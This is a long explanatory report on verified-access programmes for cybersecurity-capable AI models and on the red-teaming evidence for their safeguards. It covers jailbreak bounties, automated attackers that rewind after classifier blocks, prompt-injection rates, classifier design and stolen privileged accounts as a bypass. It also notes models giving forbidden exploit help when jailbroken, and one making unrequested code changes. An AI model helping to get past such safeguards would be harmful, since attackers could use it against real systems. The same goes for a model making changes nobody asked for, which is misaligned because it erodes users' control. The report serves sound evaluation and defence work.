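OpenAI's programme for security work began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verified their identity, companies requested access for whole teams, and OpenAI invited a smaller group to do advanced research. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI said on April 14, 2026 that it was scaling the programme up to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures were targets rather than counts of admitted users. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber,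 a version of its model trained to permit more security work.

In August OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, which SiliconANGLE describes as the starting point for most defenders, supports tasks such as scanning code for flaws, testing patches and examining malware. Daybreak Red also supports work closer to an actual attack, such as checking whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited. Blue mainly makes OpenAI's general models refuse less, while Red also includes models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

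What a customer gets depends on the model as well as the tier. In November 2026, OpenAI listed these combinations, among others:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
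| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to the more capable Astra may therefore get more refusals. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said that a small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity abilities first and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. More than two months later, OpenAI was still working on that access.

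Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Organisations go through a separate review, with stronger verification for Red. OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees admission. After approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular employees or projects. In Codex, the user must also switch it on.

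Google's counterpart for Gemini 4 Argon is the Fairwind Program.

### Enrolling through a cloud

A customer that buys through a cloud company still needs the developer's approval. Amazon (2026) announced on August 11 that eligible customers could use Daybreak Blue and Red on Bedrock, and told them to ask OpenAI or their AWS account team how to enrol. The account team can start the process, but OpenAI decides who is eligible.

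Approved customers can use fewer models with relaxed restrictions on Bedrock than directly from OpenAI. For Daybreak on Bedrock, OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber under Red, each with its own model name. Direct customers can also get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and, with Red, on Astra. AWS has sold Astra on Bedrock since September 8, but Red customers there can apparently use it only with standard safeguards.

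Customers who want Mythos apply to Anthropic, even if AWS will run the model. An administrator creates an Anthropic account, signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and links the company's AWS account by entering its 12-digit number and setting up a role that proves the company controls it. The administrator then applies to the Cyber Verification Program and, if Anthropic approves, turns on the tier for that AWS account. Mythos becomes available about five business days later. A company that has a committed contract with Anthropic also fills in a form and accepts a private offer in AWS's marketplace.

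Most Bedrock customers can't yet complete these steps. Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention and human review of automated safety flags, and it says Bedrock does not yet support this review. According to AWS's documentation, its staff may review flagged Fable 5 traffic, so Anthropic may mean a different kind of review. For now, Anthropic accepts Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention, which also exempts them from the review. It plans to admit others through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves.

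A company without an exemption can apply for all three tiers through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Two products billed through AWS have different entry conditions because different companies run the model. Customers of Google Cloud's own service for Claude can also apply for all three tiers, but they must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

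Amazon says both Daybreak models on Bedrock are designed so that nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs. This suits a bank testing its own defences, but it makes OpenAI and AWS rely more on their initial vetting and on automated checks.

### The dispute over gatekeeping

The argument for these programmes is that defenders who get a powerful model some months before attackers get anything similar can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. Meanwhile, the public version can stay restricted without holding back the people who protect important systems.

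Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) sets out the main worry, that two private companies now decide who gets the strongest tools in a competitive industry. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. If those given access can find flaws and build products that others can't match, Anthropic and OpenAI will have helped choose the winners. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets both companies earn money from their most dangerous models while they consider going public.

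Axios published this in June, when Anthropic had neither a formal application procedure for Mythos nor a timetable for one. Anthropic has since published tiers, evidence lists and target times, which address part of the complaint because applicants no longer need a contact inside the company. But Anthropic still has a lot of discretion. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and an applicant it turns down can do little except reapply after seven days.

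There is good evidence that large American organisations were admitted first. SecurityBrief UK's list of the first named supporters of OpenAI's programme includes Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Oracle, alongside a few smaller specialists such as SpecterOps. Glasswing's expansion reached 15 countries, but Mythos 5.1 was again open only to US organisations at launch. In an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the reasons for refusal include an organisation's legal and regulatory environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, neither of which a foreign firm can do anything about.

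Anthropic's evidence rules also favour established firms. A testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller company without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements are a reasonable way to detect front companies, but a new two-person firm would struggle to meet them.

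The complaint that independent researchers are shut out is partly right. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing and writing exploits, work that some freelance researchers do for a living. But both now accept individuals for defensive work, and Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos.

Anthropic's main reply is that most defenders need a model's results more than direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security runs Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. The customer never prompts Mythos and so can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security vendors to put Mythos inside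 their tools, and has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also let ordinary customers search for software flaws, but not develop exploits for them.

OpenAI has made a larger commitment to defenders with little money. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that the initiative gives priority to water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software. The form for subsidised access states that expressing interest does not guarantee funding or access to a model, so the $1 billion figure is a poor guide to how many of these organisations will benefit. OpenAI also supplies its models through partners, and named 16 large security vendors when it launched the Daybreak tiers, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized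 cyber services*.

These measures could greatly help a small hospital or water company that wants its flaws fixed but has nobody to operate a frontier model. They are less useful to a researcher who needs to write the exploit. They also don't resolve Axios' concern about competition, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose which vendors can build the strongest models into their products.

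## Tests that try to defeat the safeguards

People who want help with an attack but cannot pass a developer's vetting have to get around the public model's safeguards. Developers test how hard that is by attacking their own products and paying others to do so, a practice known as red-teaming. Testers look above all for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful tasks. A task-specific jailbreak works for only one task, so someone who needs help with every stage of an attack has to keep finding new ones.

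Some tests target the trained model alone, with the classifiers switched off, while others target the complete system. If the model gives an answer it should have refused, a classifier in the complete system may still block that answer.

### Constitutional Classifiers and what replaced them

In 2025 Anthropic protected models such as Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them versions of its models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully protected, along with a list of known weaknesses. They also saw the classifiers' scores during their attacks, whereas an ordinary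 attacker sees only whether an answer arrives.

The government testers found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic rebuilt the system's architecture instead of patching it. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic did not publish how long any of this took, so the results show that experts with inside information could defeat the 2025 system, but not how much work that required.

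For cybersecurity on Fable 5, Anthropic replaced that system with a two-stage design modelled on it. A probe first checks the model's activations on all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the outputs of the probe and classifier together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model uses tools.

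Like OpenAI's activation classifiers, the probe works only if the model's operator cooperates. A test of Anthropic's own service is good evidence for a Bedrock customer only if AWS uses the same probe and classifier with the same settings.

### Fixed sets of hostile prompts

The simplest test is to send a model a fixed list of hostile prompts and count the refusals. OpenAI based its main claim about Astra's resistance to misuse on such a test, in which Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI had instructed attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. It ran the test with its production classifiers off. OpenAI later published results for two cheaper models in the same family.

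| Share of jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |

The comparison makes the older model look worse than it would in ordinary use, because the attackers designed their prompts to beat models of its generation. The scores do not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol gives dangerous biological advice to nine out of ten people who ask, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent real traffic.

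OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks of this kind. A model can learn to recognise one attacker's habits without becoming harder to fool in general, so OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. It published only the combined scores, but Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so it must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar ones, even if it refused every familiar one. The improvement therefore did not come only from memorising one attacker's style.

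OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for the cybersecurity score. The interval accounts for chance in the selection of prompts, but not for kinds of attack that neither attacker thought of. The model still gave unsafe help on about one hostile prompt in twelve, and in normal service OpenAI relies on its other layers of safeguards to catch those.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra using its own set of harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is lower than OpenAI's own biology scores, even though SecureBio tested it with safeguards on. The two organisations wrote different prompts and used different criteria for what the model should refuse, so the figures do not contradict each other, but the gap is a good reason not to treat "98%"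 as a property of the model. Astra also refused more of the harmless requests. It answered 95.3% of them, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reports a similar test for Fable 5. An unnamed outside partner sent the launch version harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. AISI's testers, working on the same launch safeguards, developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got answers to single-message requests about finding and exploiting flaws. A perfect score against published techniques is useful because most casual attackers will copy something they found online, but it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards resist people who can invent their own techniques.

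Anthropic also tested whether the safeguards detect an attacker who doesn't try to hide. It ran the model on ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks based on real browser flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, on average after 27 turns, or steps of work. By then the model has already done some work, and how much that matters depends on the task.

Most harmful requests don't involve jailbreaks, and Anthropic tests responses to these with a broader test set covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports results without the production classifiers. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and 99.53% in the claude.ai app. Its API score was almost two percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5's, mostly because of its answers about illegal drugs.

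The app does better because Anthropic adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. On the API, the customer writes those instructions or leaves them out. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 96% of cases in the app, but in only 58% (plus or minus 14 points) through the API without a system prompt. A business that builds a chat service on the API, or on a cloud's version of it, can't count on the app's results unless it writes comparable instructions.

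### Attackers that learn from refusals

Real attackers rarely give up after one refusal. They reword the request, try a different approach, or build up to it over several messages. OpenAI imitates this with automated attackers that read Astra's answers and change their strategy. If an attacker gets 100 attempts, the model passes only when none of them produces unsafe help. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training. These tests, too, were run without Astra's production safeguards.

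The strict scoring matters because small failure rates add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, a safeguard withstands all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the earlier example of 100 attempts at 1% each, the safeguard has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of holding. The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 69 attempts, and the safeguard has less than a 1% chance of withstanding 500.

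Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, which can greatly change how often a safeguard withstands repeated attacks. Suppose that a safeguard has a weak spot on one task in ten, where each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and none on the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks a task at random and tries it 100 times will fail about 90% of the time, because most tasks have no weak spot. If an attacker instead learns from each refusal, the chance of success rises with practice, and the safeguard holds less often than the 37% expected from 100 independent attempts at 1% each. Testers therefore have to measure repeated attacks directly instead of calculating the result from a single-attempt rate.

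Gray Swan, a company that runs security tests of AI models, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who planted the instructions in 15 places would therefore have a realistic chance of succeeding against either model.

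Anthropic tests the complete system, including its classifiers, with an automated attacker built from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests. The attacker has up to 400 turns to make the target model complete a short hacking task, and it can rewind the conversation whenever a classifier blocks it. Anthropic chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

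This is the clearest evidence that Fable 5's new classifiers made a difference, because the same attacker targeted all three models. Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. It wrote at launch that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. But the tasks' simplicity also limits the favorable result, because a test made up mostly of short tasks cannot show how well the safeguards work against a long operation.

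The result also depends on how good the attacker is. Opus 4.7 was already an older model when Fable 5 went on sale, and people who attack Fable 5's successors can use better ones. In September Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, and ran the test eight times per model. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test, but the results cannot be compared directly with the June figures because of the changes.

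OpenAI used far more computing power on its search. One part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, counting only the target model's computation and not the attackers'. The attackers could read Astra's private working notes and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. Cybersecurity jailbreaks reported against earlier models no longer produced a working exploit on ExploitBench. But the search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them before continuing to test. It is reassuring that OpenAI found them first, but it also means that the safeguards got their 91.5% score and other good results while some jailbreaks were still undiscovered.

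### What 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak means

A bounty pays outsiders for each jailbreak they find, which attracts more testers, with more varied ideas, than a company can employ. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The system card describes a less impressive result in more precise terms.

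Anthropic and Gray Swan ran two competitions. In the public one, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe, which Anthropic had trained for Opus 4.8 on the same data. By June 5 participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours. They found two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, but no universal jailbreak. In the private competition, vetted participants attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic then began paying testers by the hour, partly because the bounty was so difficult that testers might lose interest.

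Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours does not show that none exist. If testers discover them at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.003, or about one jailbreak every 333 hours. At any faster rate, the bounty would have had a greater than 95% chance of producing at least one, so the result rules out those rates at 95% confidence. It is compatible with every slower rate, including one per 400 hours and a rate of zero.

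Three hundred and thirty-three hours is about two months of full-time work for one person, or less than two weeks for a team of five. A criminal group that expected to make money from the result could easily put in that much work.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions, including that the hours are right. Anthropic only estimated them, and if the true total was 500, the limit becomes one jailbreak per 167 hours. The calculation also assumes that each hour of work is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, whoever does it and whatever work came before. The public competition averaged 36 seconds per attempt, which suggests many quick tries and fewer long efforts. If a universal jailbreak takes 50 hours of connected work to develop, a specialist who keeps at it that long might find it, but 1,000 people who each spend an hour probably won't.

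The only figure for Fable 5 itself is the 2,000 failed submissions. By the same reasoning, the highest plausible success rate is about 0.15% per submission. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower, but 2,000 submissions are too few to establish that.

Anthropic lists other limits. Participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block, which Anthropic's own automated attacker could do. Real API customers can automate their attacks, although they risk losing their accounts. The private competition was also short, and vetting limited the number of participants.

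### Specialists hired by the developers

Developers also hire red-teaming firms, which are more skilled than most bounty participants but have limited time. For Fable 5, the firms mostly attacked the protected version of Opus 4.8. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* notes that 10a Labs' 20-hour ransomware test also targeted this version. For Fable 5.1, the firms attacked the model Anthropic was about to sell.

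| Tester | Target | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on a published technique | An exploit for one Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Not given | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
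| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, more than 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacker, 24 flawed code files and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two dual-use questions |
| Four private organisations | GPT-6 Astra | Not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

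The number of jailbreaks a test finds depends on what the developer counts as one. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.1, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had given only help that its policy allows. In four of these sessions, however, the testers ended up with a working exploit, after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. That is plausible for one of the four sessions, which targeted a famous flaw from 2021, but Anthropic does not present it as a test result.

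OpenAI's criteria are also demanding, since a jailbreak has to unlock help that the policy forbids and leave the model good at the task. This is a sensible way to find the dangerous cases, because some jailbreaks confuse a model so badly that its answers are useless. But testers may still have obtained some forbidden help even if no jailbreak met the criteria. A public disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak arose soon after Fable 5 went on sale, when SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claim to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic has since published a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and says it has found no evidence of one at the critical level for Fable 5 or 5.1.

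The hired testers had some advantages over criminals. OpenAI told its four organisations which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, so they could look for weak points much more systematically than an ordinary customer. But 74 hours is less than two working weeks for one person, while criminals can take as long as they like, and a working attack can be worth far more to them than a testing fee. Anthropic expects its classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and is relying on stored traffic and monitoring to catch whoever gets through after that.

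An attacker could also get around the restrictions without a jailbreak, by taking over an account that already has fewer of them. OpenAI includes this risk in its planning. In OpenAI's tests with standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With the settings for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's verified access, it completed 92%. In November, OpenAI had not yet opened Astra to Blue customers on those terms, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar jump, from 5% to 90%. For this kind of work, a stolen Blue account would be more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks, which helps to explain why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on its Advanced Account Security setting before they can use Blue.

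These results are specific to the models tested. Both companies have since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both train their activation-based classifiers separately for each model. Customers cannot assume that test results for one version apply to the next, even when the developer describes the safeguards in the same words.

### Government testers and how their verdicts reach the public

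AISI's work on Fable 5 is the most informative outside test, because AISI attacked the same safeguards that Anthropic launched, and Anthropic published the findings in AISI's own words. After quickly succeeding with single messages, AISI spent about two more days extending the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. The extended jailbreak sometimes got Fable 5 to complete several steps of a malicious task, but it did not reliably get the model to complete a whole one. AISI was still improving the attack when the model went on sale.

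The bounty counted only completed tasks, so AISI's progress does not contradict its result. But that progress shows how much the 333-hour figure depends on who is doing the testing. A few specialists took an afternoon to find a weakness that let them ask a range of forbidden questions. AISI cautioned against reading too much into its timing, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it went along. The days it spent therefore do not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

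AISI had more success with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long tasks with tools. OpenAI has since added activation classifiers and retrained its models to resist jailbreaks, so the finding does not describe Astra. The published account of Astra's jailbreak testing covers tests by OpenAI, SecureBio and the four private organisations, but none by AISI or CAISI. Either institute may have tested Astra without OpenAI reporting the result.

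Developers often decide how much of a government finding the public gets to read, and they can change the wording. In Fable 5's system card, AISI describes a working jailbreak for single messages and partial success on longer tasks. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. Later that month, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming, though it acknowledged that somebody probably would eventually. These accounts are consistent, but someone who read only the last would not learn that AISI had broken part of the defence within hours.

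The public has even less information about CAISI's opinion of Fable 5. When Anthropic restored access to the model in July, it wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the retrained safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no success rate, number of hours or description of the method, so customers cannot tell how hard the researchers tried to break the safeguards or how close they came. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a favourable verdict at that moment, but misquoting an agency of the government that had just forced it to withdraw the model would have been risky, so CAISI probably did think well of the safeguards.

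## Tests of what the models can do

The harm a jailbreak could do depends on what the underlying model can do. Developers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. They use the scores to advertise a model and to decide whether it has crossed a capability threshold and needs stronger protection. These two uses require different tests, because customers need to know how well the version they can buy will do their work with its safeguards in place, while a safety team needs to know the most the model could do if every safeguard failed.

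### How a claim about benchmarks spreads

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it described the model as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability", meaning that on almost every test in its comparison, no other model scored higher. Anthropic supported this claim with a table of scores, a system card and comments from customers who had tried the model early, and it chose which tests, rival models and customers to include.

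On the same day, AWS (2026) repeated the claim to its own customers, saying that Fable 5 "is state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". AWS named no benchmark, gave no scores or test conditions, and did not mention running any tests on Bedrock, so only the other announcement gave evidence for the claim.

The claim was also less true of Fable 5 than of Mythos 5, although Anthropic's table covered the two together. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8, an older model, when they did. Fable 5 customers therefore got about the same performance as Opus 4.8 on most biology and cybersecurity questions.

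Independent testers soon ran into this problem. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused flagged prompts sent through the API unless testers switched on a fallback to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 took over automatically, and the software recorded the switch only in a separate log. Each tester had to decide which model's answers to count. The article compares results from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, two independent testing organisations, and from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks.

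| Test of Fable 5 | Score including Opus 4.8's answers | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 64.9, first place | Not reported |
| Vals Index | 75.14%, first place | 74.92%, counting refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), run by Vals AI | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place, counting refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | 22.8%, on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone |

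The 37.6-point gap on GPQA Diamond means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of the questions. It earned about two-fifths of the marks credited to Fable 5. The overall Vals Index barely changed, presumably because few of its tasks involve restricted subjects.

On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%, slightly better than Fable 5 even on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. Anthropic's claim therefore held up on broad indexes that counted the fallback's answers, but not in the restricted sciences and not on every test of long tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions for 30 days. By September the foundation had verified scores for Fable 5.1.

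### What a score depends on

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes its test conditions, including the exact set of tasks, in enough detail to show how much they can change a result. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, because even the original programs did badly on the hidden tests. It also had experts correct 31 of 71 physics problems in another benchmark. Both changes are reasonable, but the new scores aren't comparable with scores on the original tasks.

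A model's score also depends on the tools it can use. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 65.0% with web search and the ability to run code. On a computer-aided design test, tools nearly doubled its score. The format of the test material can also affect the score. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% on OfficeQA Pro, a test about old US Treasury documents, when Anthropic supplied the documents as text. Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave Fable 5 the documents as images and reported a score of 57.9%.

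Developers usually publish results at a high effort setting, which lets the model do more work on each task and costs the customer more. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1's rating rose from 1611 at high effort to 1694 at maximum. But on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it scored best at medium effort because at higher settings it sometimes made small unrequested changes, which count as failures.

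A model's success rate depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and web work. Its average success rate was 77.8%, but it succeeded at least once on 81.5% of the tasks and all three times on 73.1%. The 81.5% figure would matter more to someone who can check the work and run it again, and the 73.1% figure to a firm that wants an unattended process.

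If every task had the same 77.8% chance of success on each independent try, Fable 5.1 would succeed at least once in three tries on about 99% of the tasks (1 − 0.222³) and all three times on about 47% (0.778³). The real figures are much closer together because the model completes most of the tasks reliably and almost always fails a smaller group. Running it again therefore helps less than the average suggests.

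Finally, results depend on how answers are graded. Many benchmarks use another AI model as the grader. On DRACO, which tests research reports, changing the grader could shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the models stayed in the same order. Changing the scoring rule can change the order. On HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations written by doctors, Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 74.2% to 68.9%. After a correction that penalises long answers, Fable 5 led by 63.3% to 62.1%.

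### Whether the score belongs to Fable or Mythos

Anthropic's summary table for the 5.1 models puts Fable and Mythos in a single column. The detailed sections of the card state which version Anthropic tested and what happened when a safeguard intervened.

| Test | Version tested | Treatment of blocked work |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and other cybersecurity tests | Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards off |
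| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Mythos 5.1 | Does not arise |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | Fable 5.1 | Scored as zero |
| OfficeQA and Legal Agent Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 answered for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology |
| Toolathlon | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 finished some tasks; others counted as failures |
| HealthBench | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 answered |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | Both, with separate scores | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answered for Fable 5.1 |

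Terminal-Bench is the most useful of these tests for estimating how much the safeguards reduce performance for an ordinary customer. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they have the same weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, and adds that the tasks involve no cybersecurity. They cover subjects such as physics simulation and computational biology.

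Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is between 2.3 and 2.8 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. Safeguards that sometimes hand work to a weaker model would also be expected to produce a gap in this direction. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

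The models were not always tested with the same safeguards. On Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 ran with its classifiers on and scored lower than Opus 5, which scored 80.6% with its classifiers off. Classifiers ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, and Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work in 11 others. Fable 5.1 would have scored only about 79% even if the four ended trials had succeeded, so those trials cannot explain the whole gap.

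Mixing versions continued with the 5.2 models. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) compared Anthropic's 14-row launch table with the announcement and the pricing page. In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the scores listed under Fable's name were those of Mythos 5.2. Seven rows had no score for either GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, so Fable could come first there without being compared with every leading rival. Vonk also found that Fable 5.2 scored below Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows and below the cheaper Opus 5.5 on one measure of office work.

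Using Mythos for cybersecurity tests makes sense for assessing danger, because it shows what an attacker who got past the safeguards could use. Anthropic reported no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.1 because the tests consistently triggered its classifiers and Opus 4.8 answered instead. For customers comparing products, a Fable score in cybersecurity is therefore a score for whichever model answers in its place.

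### Why OpenAI classed Astra as Critical

METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, compared developers' capability thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve companies it covers used such thresholds by December 2025. OpenAI's High threshold is for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and its Critical threshold is for abilities that create a new kind of threat. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

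Most companies define their thresholds in words rather than as benchmark scores, so staff have to judge whether the test results show the ability described. To justify the Critical label for Astra, OpenAI had to show either that the model could exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in many critical systems with extra defences, without human help, or that it could carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

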